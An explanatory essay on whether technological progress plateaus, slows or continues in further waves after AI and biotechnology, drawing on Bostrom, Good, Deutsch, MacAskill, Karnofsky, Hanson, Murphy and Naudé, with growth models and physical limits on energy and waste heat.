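# Whether technological progress continues after AI and biotechnology

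## The question and the possible answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology may change what people can make and do faster than any earlier technology did. Philosophers, economists and forecasters give different answers about what happens to invention after that, ranging from a lasting limit to an open-ended series of equally large changes.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. To convey the speed, it describes the century from 1925 as if everything had happened ten times faster. People walk on the moon in mid-1929, the first atomic bomb is tested about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the number of transistors on a chip grows a millionfold in four years. By 1935,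 that world has the technology ours had in 2025. The question is whether researchers in 1936 would find little left to invent, carry on at a slower rate, or keep up the pace.

### Three outcomes

A useful unit for measuring invention is the "old year", the amount of invention the world produced in a typical year before AI. A burst that fits a century of invention into a decade produces ten old years per calendar year, for a total of 100 by year ten.

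In a *plateau*, the burst ends near a lasting ceiling, and the wave was a one-off transition. Suppose the ceiling is 110 old years of invention and each decade after year ten closes half of the remaining gap. Year eleven then brings about two-thirds of an old year, and all invention after year ten totals ten old years.

*Slowing progress* means that invention never stops but each gain takes longer than the last. Suppose the first hundred old years of progress take ten calendar years, the next hundred take 20, then 40, then 80. Year eleven then brings five old years of progress, half the pace of the burst.

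*Further waves* means that later technologies change human capabilities as much as AI and biotechnology do. These waves might follow without a break, in which case year eleven brings another ten years' worth of progress at the pre-AI pace. They might also come after lulls. For example, each ten-year burst could be followed by thirty years at the pre-AI pace before the next one.

| Calendar year | Plateau | Slowing progress | Further waves, with lulls |
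|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 108 | 200 | 120 |
| 70 | 110 | 300 | 250 |
| 150 | 110 | 400 | 510 |

These totals are illustrations, not forecasts. In year 30, the path with further waves is close to the plateau and far behind slowing progress, which it overtakes only during its third burst, between years 80 and 90. Someone living through the first lull could easily mistake it for the end of progress. With these numbers, invention on the slowing path is still faster than it was before AI until year 150.

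All three outcomes assume that someone is still around to invent. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) sorts long-run futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Extinction or collapse would also end progress, whether or not anything remained to discover. The EA Forum's summary of Bostrom's scheme describes the plateau as a level "beyond which no further advancement is feasible". That is close to technological maturity, the state in which people have attained nearly all the practically important capabilities that physics permits. Progress could also level off well below maturity if people ran out of money or patience, or banned the research.

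Telling a plateau from its rivals while the wave is still rising is hard, and the mathematics explains why. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, so the quantity keeps doubling on a fixed schedule. Logistic growth begins in the same way and then levels off at a ceiling, which gives an S-shaped curve. For a quantity x, a growth rate r and a ceiling C, the two rules are:

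- exponential: dx/dt = r·x
- logistic: dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/C)

While x is small, the bracket is nearly 1 and the two rules give nearly the same growth. If both curves start at 1, with r at 10% a year and the ceiling at 100, then after 20 years the exponential curve is at 7.4 and the logistic curve is at 6.9, a gap that would be hard to detect in real measurements. After 60 years they are at 403 and 80. Fast growth in the early years of a wave is therefore poor evidence against a ceiling.

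Signs of a slowdown don't settle much either, because progress can slow without ever reaching a ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of AI systems that do AI research. The first generation finds ways to double the performance of its successor, the next achieves only a 1.5-fold gain, "and so on". Whether progress levels off depends on how the sequence continues. If the extra gain keeps halving (factors of 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125), the total improvement never reaches fivefold, however many generations follow. If the factors run 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25, the total after n generations is n + 1 times the starting level, which has no limit. Both sequences start with the same two factors, so observing only two generations wouldn't show whether progress will plateau or continue at a slowing rate.

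### What it means for progress to end

"Progress ends" can mean that the level of capability stops rising, that its growth rate falls to zero, or that economic output stops growing. One of these can easily happen without the others, although they sound alike.

Whether progress appears to continue can depend on whether we measure a technology's level or its growth rate. If a battery design gains ten units of capacity every year, going from 100 to 110 is growth of 10%, but going from 1,000 to 1,010 is growth of only 1%. The growth rate approaches zero even though capacity rises every year without limit. An economist who tracked only the growth rate would eventually report stagnation, while an engineer who tracked capacity would still see steady gains.

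Output adds a further complication. Economists usually track the level of technology through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. A common version of the formula is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings), L is labour, α is the weight of capital in production and A is TFP. Nobody observes A directly. Economists measure everything else and credit A with whatever growth the inputs leave unexplained, so A also picks up better management and plain errors in the data.

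Suppose that invention stops and A never rises again, in a world where robots can already build every part of a factory, including more robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects that AI and dextrous robots could produce an industrial base that grows by itself through many doublings. If such a base doubled every two years with no change to its designs, output would rise about a thousandfold in 20 years. The economy would boom even though technological capability had reached a plateau. This is possible because production would no longer depend on labour. α would have risen to 1, so output would grow in proportion to capital. That has never happened. As the paper points out, human labour has always complemented machines, so adding machines eventually led to a shortage of people to work with them. The doubling could continue well after invention ended, until sites, metals and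 energy ran short.

Output can fall even while technology improves. If total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 1% a year while labour and capital both shrink by 2%, output falls by about 1% a year. Plateau, slowing progress and further waves are all claims about technological capability, so output figures are only indirect evidence about them, and even TFP is a rough proxy.

### Last in size and last in kind

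Calling AI the last great technology is similarly ambiguous. AI could be last *in size*, meaning that nothing as large follows it, or last *in kind*, meaning that AI invents everything that follows, including any later wave of technology.

AI could be the last invention in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose that in year 40 an AI system designs machines that assemble goods atom by atom, and that these machines change manufacturing as much as AI changed research. AI would then be last in kind, because no human invented the machines, but not last in size. Or suppose that AI levels off as a very good laboratory assistant, and people direct research for two more centuries but never again find anything as important. AI would then be last in size, although humans would still be inventing things.

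To be last in kind, AI must at least be transformative, meaning that it can do most of the work people do, including research, and that its effects are at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. The term describes an AI's effects on the world and leaves its design open. Being transformative is not quite enough, because AI that does most of the work may still leave some of the inventing to people. If nothing could proceed without that share, however small, AI would be a very powerful partner rather than the sole inventor.

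It makes more sense to count waves of technology by their effect on what people can do than by who or what invents them. If everything that AI invents counts as part of the AI wave, then no later wave is possible by definition, and a future full of upheavals is classified the same way as a plateau. Counted by effect, the atom-by-atom machines of year 40 are a further wave.

### Why AI and biotechnology go together

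AI and biotechnology are paired here because they could change the inventors themselves, while most inventions change only what people can make. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that most new technologies are at best a one-off multiplier on researchers' productivity. For example, a better microscope makes biologists more productive once, but it does not design the next microscope. AI might raise productivity repeatedly, because better AI can help to build better AI.

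Biotechnology could speed up invention by improving the researchers themselves. A treatment that gave scientists another thirty working years, or better memories, would increase the supply of research even without computers. The size of this effect is unclear. The paper notes that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although human brains and schooling differ only modestly, and it concludes that smarter AI systems could be worth far more than extra copies. The same reasoning applies to people only if biology explains much of the gap in productivity. Even then, children with altered genes would need a couple of decades to grow up and train, so AI is more likely than biotechnology to speed up invention soon.

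The popular name for AI and biotechnology, "the coming wave," comes from a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the writer Michael Bhaskar. *The Coming Wave* applies the phrase to an emerging cluster of technologies around AI and synthetic biology, the ability to design new organisms or redesign existing ones. Suleyman and Bhaskar pair the two because, they argue, nearly everything in the human world comes from living systems or from human intelligence, and people are now learning to engineer both.

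Suleyman's book defines a wave as the worldwide spread of a generation of technology that grows up around a new general-purpose technology. Economists use "general-purpose technology" for one that the whole economy uses and that prompts many further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and *Assessing the nature of nanotechnology* (Youtie, Iacopetta and Graham, 2007) mentions the long series of later innovations that followed from the electric dynamo. Because Suleyman defines a wave by its spread, however, a wave could continue for decades after the technology's capability has reached a plateau.

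Several passages in the book suggest that more waves will follow the coming one. "This one is just the latest", Suleyman and Bhaskar write. The Air University review of the book reports a count of 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, with the 25th now in progress. survival8's *When the Wave Becomes a Superwave (Ch6)* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of the sixth chapter, places nanotechnology on the horizon beyond the present cluster, still speculative, with atoms as programmable building blocks. It also says that waves once arrived thousands of years apart, then hundreds, and now arrive years or even months apart. Bhaskar and Suleyman's own summary of the book calls the coming wave "poised to be the most transformational in human history", which leaves open whether a more transformational one will follow.

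This is weak evidence, because the shrinking intervals depend heavily on how one counts waves. Waves that arrive months apart overlap, and could be counted as five waves or as one. The book already includes robotics, quantum computing and new energy sources in the coming wave. If fusion power transformed the economy in the 2050s, one reader could count it as part of that wave and another as part of the next. Suleyman also argues that people need and want new technology. He warns that stagnant societies have tended to be unstable and prone to collapse, and in a line quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, he calls the human appetite for invention "insatiable". That may be true, but wanting new inventions does not guarantee that people will be able to make them.

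Attempts to predict the next wave of technology also have a poor record. In 2007, Youtie and colleagues asked whether nanotechnology was becoming a general-purpose technology, and sixteen years later Suleyman's book still described it as a future technology. Just after the Second World War, nuclear technology attracted far more public attention and government money than computing, which had few enthusiasts.

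### Kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on the choice between the three outcomes, and they settle different parts of it.

- Philosophical argument can establish whether a finished technology is a coherent idea and whether a plateau must come eventually. It has little to offer on dates.
- Physical calculation can put a height on some ceilings, for instance in computing or energy, and so show how much room is left.
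- Economic theory and models can work out which assumptions lead to a plateau, to slowing progress or to ever faster growth. Whether the assumptions hold is a matter for data.
- Historical data can reveal whether earlier waves came at any regular interval, and what happened to growth once each had passed.
- Measurements of research can tell whether each further gain already costs more effort than the last, as slowing progress would require.
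- Observation of AI and biotechnology in use can show whether the new tools are bringing that cost down across whole fields or only at certain steps.
- Forecasts record what informed people expect and where they disagree. They settle the least, although they may be the only evidence that attaches a probability to each outcome.

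## Philosophical arguments about whether technology can be completed

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a fairly exact version of the idea that technology could one day be finished. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and the materials available. Bostrom does not define "basic capability" precisely, but it most naturally means something broad, like curing infections, rather than a particular drug.

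The conjecture is bold because it implies that the final result does not depend on the path research takes. Funding may determine whether fusion power or gene therapy comes first, but Bostrom argues that if research continues, people will get the neglected capability anyway, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding have made it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. In a footnote, he compares research to sand poured into a large but finite box. The way you pour affects where the first piles form, but the box eventually fills up if you keep pouring.

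Bostrom gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that even endless effort would never produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere, as with a treatment that required experiments no society ever allowed. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* entry gives a stronger version that covers all the technological capabilities physics allows, which makes it much easier to refute. For example, it would be false if nobody ever made a working watch out of table salt, but this would not refute Bostrom's version.

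The conjecture leads to technological maturity only with a further assumption, such as that the list of important capabilities is finite. If it is, people eventually attain the last one, and capability then stays level. If the list is endless and people attain one item a year, they eventually attain any given item, so the conjecture is true, but they never finish the list. They could still reach maturity, which requires only nearly all of the important capabilities, if the items became less important quickly enough. If each item mattered half as much as the one before, the first ten would account for 99.9% of the total importance.

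Bostrom assumes that his box is finite. His discussion of cyclical theories of history gives this assumption some support. He points out that a closed system with finitely many states must eventually settle into one of them or repeat itself, and that even a system with infinitely many states may have only finitely many that anyone could tell apart. By the same reasoning, a civilisation confined to a limited region could make only finitely many noticeably different things. That favours an eventual plateau, but the number could be so large that the ceiling would make no practical difference for an extremely long time. Other writers take the ceiling for granted. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, for instance, treats maturity as the inevitable flattening of exponential growth into an S-curve.

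### The case against a low ceiling

Bostrom also argues that a plateau is unlikely, but he uses the word only for progress that levels off below what he calls the posthuman condition. This is a level of technology or wealth that would radically change human life, for example through enormously long lifespans or minds running on computers. He would count a civilisation that reached technological maturity and stayed there as posthuman, even though its progress had ended. Even if his argument works, progress could still end after a civilisation reaches the posthuman condition.

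Bostrom first considers the possibility that technology stops roughly where it is. Humanity would then have just reached its final condition, during a period of exceptionally fast change. Stopping here would also break some long trends. Writing in 2007, Bostrom calculated that if the economic growth of the previous half century continued, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100. People can also already describe important capabilities that nobody has yet. For example, if medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about a thousand years. Bostrom asks doubters whether they think such things are impossible or just slow to arrive, and whether they think nobody will achieve them in 200 years, or even in 10,000.

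A plateau somewhat above today's level is harder to rule out, so he looks for something that could cause one. He rejects the simplest candidate, natural law, because physics appears to permit posthuman forms of organisation and he sees no fundamental obstacle to building the technology for them.

Another possible cause of a permanent plateau is difficulty, but only if the task cannot be divided into feasible steps. A long series of hard steps would only delay progress, because people who can manage each step will eventually finish, even if every step takes a thousand years. An example of an indivisible task would be building a machine with a million parts that shows no sign of working until every part is right. Its builders could not find the design by trial and error, and they could not test the parts separately.

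Several writers have suggested that complexity limits real technologies. In *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow argued that safety mechanisms often backfire because they make a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail. Hiring more guards, for example, raises the chance that an attacker can recruit one of them. Jaron Lanier has argued that software development has hit a complexity barrier. Bostrom finds problems with all of these arguments, but his main reply is that a plateau requires every route to the posthuman condition to be blocked, and biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI each offer one.

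This reply is weaker if the barriers have a common cause. Suppose each of the three fields has a 20% chance of hitting an insurmountable barrier. If the barriers are independent, the probability that all three fields hit one is 0.8%. If they all depend on the same fact about very complex systems, the probability is 20%. Bostrom also considers a barrier in social organisation, modelled on Joseph Tainter's theory that societies collapse when the benefits of added complexity no longer outweigh its burdens. He replies that it's unclear whether the necessary technologies would need a more complex society than the present one.

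Even if Bostrom's argument is sound, we can't use it to tell whether progress will slow or come in further waves. He explicitly sets timescales aside, so his argument is consistent with each step taking ten times as long as the last.

### How progress could end early

The completion conjecture has a condition, and there are several ways for research to stop before the box is full. One is a deliberate halt, or a halt that institutions and attitudes bring about without anyone intending it. Bostrom sees four difficulties with this:

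- Enough people would have to turn against invention to overcome what now looks like an inexorable process.
- The halt would have to reach every country and every underground group.
- It would have to last for tens of thousands of years and beyond.
- Whatever achieved all this could not itself transform the human condition. Mind control or total surveillance might stop research, but the resulting society might well be posthuman.

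The last difficulty is mostly about labels, since a government that used total surveillance to freeze technology would have stopped invention, whatever we called the society. Later in the paper, Bostrom accepts that a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance could sustain a plateau. AI might also reduce the second and third difficulties, because automated monitors could watch far more people than human police can and would not retire. A permanent halt may therefore be easier to enforce after the AI wave than before it, although this doesn't make anyone likely to choose one.

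Extinction is the most obvious way for progress to end early. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of humanity failing to survive the next five centuries at 30%, and that the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving this century. Bostrom himself wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the risk of existential disaster below 25%, counting permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects as well as extinction. These figures are the personal judgements of a few writers, and Bostrom warns that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. He also suggests that the yearly risk could fall a great deal once superintelligent planning or self-sustaining space colonies exist. Human extinction would not necessarily end progress, because machines that destroyed humanity could go on doing research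 and bring technology to completion.

Civilisation might also collapse and recover repeatedly. Bostrom thinks an endless cycle is improbable because it needs a finely tuned cause that brings down every advanced civilisation but never kills everybody. If each cycle has a 5% chance of ending in extinction or in escape to a higher level, the chance that the pattern lasts for 100 cycles is about 0.6%. The pattern could still last for ever if the chance of ending it shrinks quickly enough. If that chance is 1/4 in the first cycle, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the pattern has an even chance of never ending. A single collapse followed by recovery would only delay completion, and people living through it would see something like a long lull between waves.

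### Good's last invention

The best-known argument that AI would be the last invention comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It goes as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
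4. So "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

Quotations of Good's sentence often leave out its condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The conclusion is that people would no longer *need to* invent, though they might go on doing so for pleasure, much as people still play chess although computers play it better. The third step requires invention to continue, because the machines keep designing better machines. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted an "explosive development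 in science", by which he meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen, with human scientists perhaps playing a secondary role. On this view, AI would be the last invention people need to make, but it would speed up invention, and a later technology could still have effects just as large.

In the 1962 essay, Good also considered what would happen if machines never did better than work that gifted people would find uninspired. He thought it "odds on" that no such limit existed. If it did, he wrote, the main hope for an explosion in science would be specially bred men and women, who might then find a way for machines to get past the limit. This is an early pairing of AI with biotechnology.

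Good's argument doesn't establish how long the explosion would last. The machine "could design even better machines", but the four steps don't specify how much better. If the gains shrink quickly enough, as in the earlier example of AI systems doing AI research, improvement levels off even though every step holds. Bostrom reports this as the standard sceptical objection, that researchers find the easiest improvements first, so intelligence has to grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. In a note printed after Good's 1962 essay, the editor similarly suggests that some scientific problems might take even a very good AI a very long time. The editor's example, psychical research, is a poor one, but the point also applies to problems where the slow part is waiting for an experiment to finish.

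Good's own guess was that all this would happen in 1978. The argument is equally valid for any date.

### Deutsch's case for unbounded progress

David Deutsch, a physicist and a pioneer of quantum computation, rejects the idea of completion. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that progress is unbounded and doesn't have to end in either catastrophe or some kind of completion. The Marginalian's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) quotes him as saying that it has "no necessary end". This doesn't guarantee that progress will continue, since an asteroid, for example, could still end it.

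David Deutsch argues that explanatory knowledge differs from most adaptations, which work only in particular circumstances. A polar bear's fur, for example, is of little use in a desert. Explanatory knowledge gives people a power to transform nature that is ultimately limited "only by universal laws", according to a passage collected in Goodreads' *The Beginning of Infinity Quotes*. He concludes that any physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge", according to the reading notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*.

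The same notes include an objection that Deutsch discusses, from the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Haldane. Our senses can't detect neutrinos, so why should we expect our brains to be able to understand the universe? Perhaps we've been lucky so far. One answer is that people have detected neutrinos with instruments, and AI might similarly make up for the limits of our brains. But that only helps if a more capable mind can understand what we can't, and the neutrino example doesn't prove that.

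Deutsch argues that progress has no final stage because it consists of correcting errors, and there are always more to correct. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in stressing that knowledge is open-ended, according to Times Higher Education's review, *The Beginning of Infinity*. Solutions also create new problems, as when the use of antibiotics led to resistant bacteria. Deutsch told the science writer John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that the world would never be perfected, even after people had eliminated everything they now consider a problem.

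Despite their different conclusions, Bostrom and Deutsch both think that physics sets the outer limit and that difficulty alone doesn't stop people for ever. Deutsch goes further, telling Horgan that only the laws of physics can make it impossible to create knowledge. That would rule out Bostrom's first exception, technology that is possible but permanently too hard. Deutsch leaves room for the second exception, because a thing can be achievable without anyone achieving it. He writes in a passage reposted as *The Principle of Optimism* that optimism is, in the first instance, "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". Bostrom's conjecture, by contrast, is a prediction about what people will do if they keep trying.

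Bostrom and Deutsch also mean different things by progress. Bostrom counts important basic capabilities, while Deutsch means the growth of knowledge. Mathematicians could go on proving new theorems forever, even after engineers had built every kind of machine worth having. Progress in Bostrom's sense would then have ended while progress in Deutsch's sense continued, so both could be right.

Bostrom's and Deutsch's views still conflict if new explanations keep revealing important new capabilities. Someone listing important capabilities in 1800 might have included flight and a cure for tuberculosis, but not gene editing, because nobody knew about genes. Bostrom could answer that gene editing was already among the capabilities that physics permits, whether or not anyone had thought of it. That is fair, but his argument then depends on the set of those capabilities being finite, and Deutsch's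 argument gives a reason to doubt that anyone could check this. A civilisation that believed it had reached technological maturity might lack the explanation that would show it what was missing.

Even if Deutsch is entirely correct, his argument doesn't imply further waves of progress. Progress could be unbounded even if each new explanation took twice as long to find as the last. His argument counts against an inevitable plateau, but it is compatible with both of the other outcomes.

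### Whether most progress comes early or late

If technology can be completed, or nearly so, most of the work might be done within a few years of superintelligence arriving or be spread over millennia. The question of timing comes up in a debate about whether we live at an unusually influential time. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) argues against Derek Parfit's claim that we live during "the hinge of history", partly because any given time is very unlikely to be the most important one, and partly because people's ability to influence events has been growing and should continue to grow.

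MacAskill nevertheless gives some weight to an argument based on economic growth. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the world economy grows by around 3.5% a year. Even 2% growth could not last for 10,000 years without absurd results, so fast growth must be confined to a short part of history. During that period, people explore possible inventions faster and are more likely to find the critical ones, such as AI or especially dangerous weapons. MacAskill concludes that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000-year period we live in.

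But most progress may come later, even if progress is fast soon. Invention depends on how much people and machines think and how well they do it. If civilisation survives, nearly all of that thinking will happen after superintelligence arrives. Researchers could keep finding better ways to use computation even if the yearly supply stopped growing. On this view, it would be surprising if a tiny early fraction of all thinking produced the great majority of inventions.

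Whether it would be surprising depends on diminishing returns. Suppose we count all human thinking before superintelligence as one unit, and superintelligent machines then supply 100 units a year for 10,000 years. The first decade contains 0.1% of the machines' thinking. Its share of the progress they make could be almost anything:

| How thinking turns into progress | Share made in the first decade |
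|---|---|
| Every unit adds the same amount | 0.1% |
| Every doubling of the total thinking done so far adds the same amount | 50% |
| Every 200 units close half the remaining gap to a ceiling | 97% |

Someone who expects most progress to come soon after superintelligence has to assume something like the last row, with a ceiling low enough for a short burst to get close to it. Someone who expects most progress to come later has to assume that returns fall slowly and that no extinction or permanent halt cuts the 10,000 years short. Showing that most thinking happens later isn't enough, because in the middle row 99.9% of the thinking comes after the first decade but produces only half of the progress.

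The middle row also shows how both sides could be partly right. The first decade brings about ten doublings, and the next ten take 9,990 years, so the average pace drops by a factor of about a thousand. After the first decade, half of all progress still lies ahead, but it comes so slowly that each generation would notice very little of it. MacAskill's argument depends only on the early speed, provided that the critical inventions come during the fast period.

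That still doesn't single out the present. The post *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* reads MacAskill's argument as pointing to some time in the next few thousand years. It also suggests that altruists concerned with the long run may have less influence during fast growth, because everything is changing so quickly. *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) objects that MacAskill's definition of an influential time is ambiguous.

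## What physics allows and how far away its limits are

The claim that growth of 2% a year could not last for 10,000 years rests on a short calculation. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, sets it out for 8,200 years. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years its size has multiplied by

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and people could not travel beyond it in that time even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. The atom count errs on the high side, because Karnofsky took the highest estimate of the galaxy's mass listed on Wikipedia and treated all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element, which gives 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. Most of that mass is dark matter, which probably doesn't consist of atoms.

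The economist Robin Hanson (2009) had already made the argument with a faster growth rate in *Limits to growth*, and MacAskill makes it with a smaller number of atoms. The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2017) quotes Hanson's figures in *The future of growth*.

| | Growth | Years | Economy multiplies by | Atoms | Today's economies per atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2% a year | 8,200 | 3 × 10^70 | under 10^70 | at least 3 |
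| MacAskill | 2% a year | 10,000 | 10^86 | under 10^67 | at least 10^19 |
| Hanson | doubling every 15 years | 10,000 | 10^200 | 10^70 | 10^130 |

The atom counts differ because the writers count different regions. MacAskill counts only atoms within 10,000 light-years of Earth, the furthest anyone could travel in 10,000 years. Hanson includes everything within a million light-years, most of which is in our own galaxy, to show that even matter far out of reach would not be enough. The choice hardly affects the result. At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes about 350 years, so an atom count a thousand times too high puts the limit only about 350 years too late.

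Karnofsky sees three ways for today's growth to end. In stagnation, it slows gradually until the economy reaches its maximum size. In an explosion, it speeds up and the economy reaches the same maximum much sooner. An economy that doubled every year could do so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most 20 years. In a collapse, a catastrophe sets civilisation back so far that it never regains today's growth. He doubts that stagnation is the most likely of the three, because growth has sped up over the long run.

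### Value without atoms

Atoms may be the wrong thing to count, because value also depends on how they are arranged. People will pay more for a good novel than a bad one, even though it uses no more paper. *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009), a blog reply to Hanson, suggests that there may be more "room at the bottom" than his count allows. Possible arrangements also far outnumber atoms. For example, 300 switches, each either on or off, have about 10^90 possible settings. But an arrangement can't be used until someone builds it, so an enormous number of possible designs doesn't guarantee enormous value.

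In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky accepts that economic value might not be limited by the number of atoms. A single experience could push the economy past his limit if people valued it at 10^71 times what the world now produces in a year. But someone who valued it that much and was indifferent to risk would accept near-certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If the galaxy held one person for every atom and they all took that gamble, they would probably all die.

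He also tries a more generous scenario, in which the best second of your life is worth a year of world output and every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would still reach that level in 9,150 years. (He uses 3 × 10^8 seconds in a year, ten times too many, but correcting this only shortens the time to about 9,000 years.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times better than that.

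Karnofsky concedes that this was "never meant to be a mathematical proof" and that such growth is possible in theory. He argues that a trend a couple of centuries old gives little reason to expect another 10,000 years of it. This argument is persuasive, provided that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever is valuable, an assumption he states.

Even so, the argument is about the size of the economy, and people could go on inventing after the economy stopped growing. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Econlib (2009), Hanson also expects people to eventually learn everything worth knowing, but counting atoms can't establish that.

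### Energy and waste heat

Energy is easier to count than value. The physicist Thomas Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, starts from the world's present use of 18 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts) and assumes growth of 2.3% a year. This roughly matches the past century and has the convenience of being a factor of ten every hundred years. At that rate, human energy use would exceed:

- all the sunlight that reaches Earth, in just over 400 years
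- the entire output of the Sun, in 1,300 years
- the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, in 2,400 years.

The last step is impossible because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Nuclear fusion would not sustain growth for long, because within 1,400 years the reactors would have to produce more power than the Sun. Vinding estimates that turning all the galaxy's remaining ordinary matter into new stars would allow only about 50 more years of growth.

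On Earth, heat becomes a problem before these numbers run out. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose it only by radiating it into space. Murphy estimates the average surface temperature T, in kelvin, as

T = [(S + p·e^(rt)) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

Here S is the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 960 watts per square metre of the planet's disc, and p is the waste heat in the year 2000, about 0.1 watts on the same basis. The growth rate r is 0.023, t is the number of years since 2000, σ is a physical constant that relates temperature to radiation, and the 33 allows for the greenhouse effect. With these numbers, waste heat warms the planet by about 0.07°C after one century and 0.7°C after two, which people living then would barely notice. The warming reaches 7°C after three centuries and 50°C after four, and the surface reaches the boiling point of water soon afterwards.

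This limit is partly avoidable. Solar panels mostly capture energy that would have warmed the planet anyway, although they can never capture more than arrives. Factories in space could release their heat without warming the Earth, and the next limit would then be the Sun's output. Murphy thinks growth in energy use will probably stop within decades, before it could boil the oceans, for more ordinary reasons such as the depletion of fossil fuels.

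The economy can keep growing on a fixed supply of energy only if the energy used per dollar of output keeps falling. It has been falling by about 1% a year, but electric motors are already 80–90% efficient and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum, so Murphy expects most devices to improve by much less than tenfold.

The rest of the growth would have to come from activities that use few physical resources, such as counselling or trading fine art. If physical goods make up half the economy when energy use levels off, and total output keeps growing by 2.3% a year, their share falls to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. Murphy finds this absurd because food and energy would be almost free, so one person could afford to buy them all and then raise the price.

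This argument depends on a minimum share for physical goods, and nobody knows what it is. Murphy uses 25% as an illustration, which would limit the economy to doubling after energy use levels off. A minimum of 1% would allow the economy to grow fiftyfold, but at 2.3% a year that takes just 170 years. So the date when growth ends isn't very sensitive to the exact minimum, as long as there is one. Murphy also says that the end of economic growth "need not translate to an end to innovation".

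### Naudé's estimates for industrial civilisation

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026), a discussion paper from the labour economics network IZA@LISER, the economist Wim Naudé takes Murphy's limit as one sign that industrial civilisation is in its final phase. He compares economic growth since 1700 to a tumour that grows until it kills its host. He estimates that industrial civilisation will last another 8 years to 13,000 years and that economic growth will end in less than 400 years. He also estimates that growth driven by artificial superintelligence could boil the oceans about 26 years after the superintelligence is invented.

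The first estimate uses a method devised by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. If the present is a random moment in the lifetime of industrial civilisation, there is a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95% of that lifetime. In that case, the time remaining is between 1/39 and 39 times the time elapsed. Industrial civilisation is 326 years old if it began in 1700, so the range is 8 to 12,714 years.

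This method uses no facts about energy, weapons or AI, and its answer depends on what is being measured. Gott started from the origin of the human species, 200,000 years ago, and got an upper bound of 7.8 million years. The formula gives industrial civilisation a 50% chance of ending within 326 years, but Naudé treats 6,500 years, the middle of the range, as its average lifetime.

He also makes an estimate based on births. About 117 billion people have been born so far. If we are at a random position in the sequence of all human births, there's an even chance that no more than another 117 billion will follow. At the present 134 million births a year, that many would take 873 years. If the population shrank to 2.9 billion by 2200 and stayed there, it would take about 3,500 years.

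Naudé estimates that, with superintelligence, waste heat would warm the Earth's surface from 15°C to 100°C in 26 years. That warming would take about 220,000 TW of waste heat, roughly 12,000 times current energy use. He assumes that superintelligence raises economic growth to 35% a year and that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast, which is 31.5% a year. But his estimate uses 35% for energy growth. The correct figure on his assumptions is about 30 years, which he also gives elsewhere in the paper.

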